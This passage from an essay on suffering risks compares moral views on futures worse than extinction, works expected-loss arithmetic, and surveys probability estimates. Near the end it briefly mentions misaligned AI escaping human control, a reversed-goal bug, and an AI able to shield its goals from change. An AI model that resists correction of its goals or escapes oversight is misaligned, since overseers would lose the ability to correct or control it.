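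| View | Empty | Repeated pleasure | Mixed | Torment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Suffering-focused, weighted | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Suffering-focused, lexical | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
| Pluralism | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No weight to creating happy lives | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |

A classical utilitarian adds up the value of the lives and gets 0, 100, 60 and −100. A weighted suffering-focused view multiplies each unit of suffering by a weight w greater than 1. The mixed universe is then worth 90 − 30w, so it is worse than an empty one if w is above 3.

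On a lexical view, as DiGiovanni describes it, some forms of suffering are so bad that it is better not to increase them, whatever else is at stake. No number of happy beings could then make up for the 30 who suffer. The table shows negative utilitarianism, the version in which only suffering counts. On other lexical views, happiness breaks ties, so repeated pleasure would rank first.

Pluralists disagree about these rankings. Their row in the table assumes that friendship and discovery are worth more than the suffering of the 30. A pluralist who gave suffering more weight would rank the mixed universe below the empty one. Yudkowsky would rank repeated pleasure and an empty universe about equally.

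The last row reflects the Asymmetry, the principle that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, it matters how suffering is distributed among lives. Suppose the mixed universe instead had 120 beings, each with 0.75 units of happiness and 0.25 of suffering. The classical total would still be 60, but nobody's life would be bad on balance, so under the Asymmetry this universe would rank equal to an empty one.

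Torment ranks last in all five rows, but the rows differ on the mixed universe, the outcome most like a scaled-up version of the present. In *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, the essayist Michael Dickens suggests that a galaxy full of humans and wild animals could be worse than extinction. He adds that the animals' suffering may matter even more to people who reject the total view, because they don't think creating happy humans can outweigh it.

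DiGiovanni argues that agreement that severe suffering is bad gives people who are unsure which moral view is right a reason to work on preventing it. Others argue that moral uncertainty is instead a reason to prioritise keeping humanity alive, so that it has time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that human values usually no longer determine what happens in futures with astronomical suffering either, so the argument doesn't favour preventing extinction over preventing those futures.

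### When a rarer outcome matters more

Even people who agree on the ranking can disagree about which risk matters more. As in the earlier comparison of expected losses, give extinction a 10% chance and a value of 0, and let the best future be worth 1. If a future of torment is worth −r and has a 0.01% chance, a thousand times less than extinction, the expected loss from extinction is still 0.1, and the expected loss from torment is

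0.0001 × (1 + r).

If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, the expected loss from torment is about 1, which is ten times the expected loss from extinction. The table gives the results for other ratios.

| Ratio of worst to best (r) | Expected loss from torment | Compared with extinction | Chance of torment at which the two risks are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1/500 | 1 in 20 |
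| 10 | 0.0011 | About 1/90 | 1 in 110 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | About 1/10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 999 | 0.1 | Equal | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 | About 10 times | About 1 in 100,000 |

The ratio r depends on how much suffering and happiness the two futures would contain and on how much each counts morally. If the amounts are equal, r is 1 for a classical utilitarian and 10 for someone who gives suffering ten times the weight.

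For someone who gives no weight to creating happy lives, the loss from extinction is mainly the deaths of people alive today. If a future of torment would have 10²⁰ victims, and each counts as much as one of those deaths, torment is the larger risk when it is more than about one twelve-billionth as likely as extinction.

Some of the moral views discussed earlier limit how good the future can be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, argues that there is no matching limit on how bad it can be. In the essay's example, the solar system is about to become a hell for a huge number of beings. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of the painless ending is above 90%. (The essay gives the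 condition as a chance below 10%, which seems to swap the two probabilities.) Many people would hesitate to use it if that chance were much lower, which suggests the extra victims still count.

If value has a ceiling but no floor, r is enormous. Suppose a good society in one solar system is already close to the ceiling, and about 10²² star systems are within reach. The worst feasible future is then more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, and humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of that future were more than one in 10²². Forethought treats this as a problem for anyone who uses a ceiling to defend a focus on survival, and doesn't endorse promoting extinction.

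### Whether pain can be stronger than pleasure

Human experience suggests that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure. Few people would accept an hour of the worst torture in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that this is a poor guide to what future technology could produce. An injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, while a single act of sex improves them only a little. Evolution would therefore tend to make the worst pain stronger than the best pleasure, but a designer of artificial minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

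Shulman imagines "hedonium", computers built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", computers built to produce as much pain as possible. By default he expects the two to be equally efficient, because intense pleasure and intense pain make similar demands on consciousness, memory and decision-making. In a galaxy that contained much of either, ordinary human and animal lives would contribute almost nothing to the total pleasure and pain. If a civilisation spent 1% of its resources on hedonium and 0.1% on dolorium, pleasure would far outweigh pain. The two would balance only if dolorium were ten times as efficient as hedonium.

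A commenter on Shulman's essay objects that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that it is easy to cause pain by stimulating nerves but hard to cause pleasure. Shulman replies that these facts also come from evolution. Damage is easy to detect at one place on the body, so animals have direct connections between certain nerves and pain, but an artificial mind need not have them. Another commenter suspects that the two substances would tend to appear together, because threats to make dolorium would be most useful against groups that cared about pleasure and pain.

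In his reply to Shulman, Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything until someone defines a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain. He likens it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a person can notice, but it is unclear how this would apply to a fish, let alone to hardware that nobody has built. Knutsson adds that equal efficiency would not imply equal intensity, and that dolorium might be cheaper to build even if it used the same energy to run.

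The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the symmetry between pleasure and suffering on philosophical grounds. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so no pleasure could match the worst suffering.

Shulman's argument weakens the case from human experience for asymmetry, but it doesn't establish that r is 1. It also applies mainly to hedonists. A pluralist's best future would contain friendship, knowledge and variety, which may take far more energy than hedonium to produce the same value. Even if Shulman is right about pleasure and pain, r could be well above 1 for a pluralist whose worst future is still close to a universe of dolorium.

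### Whether futures divide into good and worthless

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Forethought explains that this makes sense if nearly all futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and nobody can move the future to a point in between. The fragility of value seems to support this view of the future.

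The essay rejects this picture. One argument for it is that any sufficiently good society will eventually become the best one. The essay replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

Another argument is that the best way to use resources may be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other. Forethought is undecided about this, but warns against inferring it from the fact that most possible uses are worthless. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The same warning applies to estimating the value of an AI's chosen future from the average over all possible outcomes, as in the version of the fragility argument that Carlsmith describes.

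Different groups might also divide up space. If some use their share well and others badly, the total value could be anywhere between the extremes, and could be negative if some cause suffering.

Following Maxipok can therefore lead to bad choices. In one of the essay's examples, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable. Someone following Maxipok would choose the government, even though it would lower the future's expected value from 0.99 to 0.95 (counting survival without the government as 1 and extinction as 0).

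The rule is even less suitable for futures below zero, because it counts them all as failures, however bad they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a future worth −100 has a 1% chance of happening. Making that future half as bad would raise the expected value by 0.5, as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points when the alternative to extinction is a future worth 1. Such improvements could last, because values and institutions may become permanent this century. Forethought considers this at least as likely as extinction.

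### Published probability estimates

Few people have published estimates of how likely bad futures are, and those estimates measure different things. In an essay first written in 2011 and last updated in 2019, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He reaches this figure by weighing ways colonisation could reduce suffering against ways it could increase it. For example, humans might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but they might also spread Earth's animals to planets that have none. He also notes that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used the rest for computing could run far more minds.

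Tomasik's 70% estimate leaves out happiness, so anyone who values happiness can't use it as the probability of a future worse than extinction. In 2020 Dickens collected three answers to whether human colonisation of space would cause "net suffering". Tomasik had said 72%, the researcher Pablo Stafforini 1%, and Dickens himself 40%. Much of the gap came from the wording, because Stafforini had subtracted suffering from happiness and Tomasik had not. Tomasik later put the chance at slightly below 50% on Stafforini's reading, and Stafforini said he no longer endorsed his 1%.

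Dickens also polled 12 members of an online group about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. On average, they gave a 19% chance that humanity would achieve its potential and a 39% chance that it would survive and avoid dystopia but fall short of its potential. The remaining 42% covers both dystopia and extinction, which the poll didn't separate. Answers to every question ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. Dickens's own estimate was a one in three chance of a long-lasting civilisation that is "net negative or only weakly net positive", a category that includes both futures that are bad overall and futures that are slightly good.

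The largest survey is *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which asked experts about computer systems that have experiences and can fare at least roughly as well or badly as a human. They had to assume that the first such system would use machine learning and exist by 2040. Of the 52 who answered a question about welfare ten years later, 20% expected total welfare to be negative. The median answer was 5 on a scale where 4 is roughly neutral and 7 is strongly positive.

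Optimists in the survey thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, partly because happy ones could be more productive. Pessimists thought people would treat digital minds as tools, training might be painful, and the law would not protect them. The stakes could grow quickly, since the median expert expected digital minds to collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans within ten years of the first one.

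The 20% figure is the share of experts who expected a negative total, not the probability of one. The question also covered only the first decade, left out humans and animals, and wasn't about AI that had escaped human control. None of the figures in these sources is an estimate of how likely a misaligned AI is to produce a future worse than extinction. The figures are all personal judgements, with no track record of similar events to check them against.

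### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some people think the worst outcomes are too unlikely to affect what anyone should do. One participant in *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argued that a reversed goal would cause maximum harm only if everything else about the AI were nearly perfect, which suggests a probability near zero. Another participant estimated the probability at about one in 30,000. If extinction has a 10% chance, a one in 30,000 risk outweighs it when r is above 2,999, so even these two people could disagree about whether to worry.

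Reasoning from small probabilities and huge stakes can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. If there is any chance the stranger will keep the promise, the expected gain is infinite, yet handing over the money seems foolish. One solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, though any threshold looks arbitrary.

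The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that it may be reasonable to ignore extremely small probabilities but denies that the probability of an s-risk is that small. Like Althaus and Gloor, it points to the many separate routes to astronomical suffering. Most would involve familiar causes, such as cruelty, indifference and natural selection. New technology could make these causes more powerful, and there would be more victims in a larger population.

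The number of separate routes to an outcome worse than extinction matters only if each is reasonably likely. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of nearly 10%, but ten with a one-in-a-million chance each give about one in 100,000. Several routes also share a requirement, since suffering workers, suffering simulations and dolorium are all impossible if digital minds can't suffer.

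Factory farming and the suffering of wild animals make it fairly easy to imagine a large future with a great deal of suffering, but moral views differ on whether such a future would be worse than extinction. A universe of torment would be worse than extinction on all of these views, but there is much less precedent for it.

The stakes are also finite, unlike those in Pascal's mugging, because an AI can use only the matter and energy within its reach, whereas the mugger can promise any sum. If value had an upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous good could no longer dominate every decision, which would remove part of the remaining problem. But if Forethought is right that value has no lower limit, a tiny chance of an enormous harm could still dominate.

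Uncertainty about r creates a similar problem. Someone who is 99% sure that r is 1, but gives a 1% chance that it is a million, has an average r of about 10,000. On the figures used earlier, this average makes torment a larger risk than extinction, almost entirely because of a moral view the person thinks is probably wrong. Forethought makes this objection to averaging over views about how good the best uses of resources are. There is always a more extreme view to consider, and the probabilities of such views may not fall as fast as their stakes rise, so the average may not be finite.

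Someone who accepts that the probabilities are high enough still needs to know which actions would lower them. DiGiovanni discusses the objection that effects on the distant future are too hard to predict because later events could cancel or reverse them. He responds by suggesting a search for conditions that could soon become permanent, such as the goals of the first AI able to protect its own goals from change. This approach requires predicting only which lasting state the world will enter, although he admits it may be very hard to tell which of those states would lead to more suffering.
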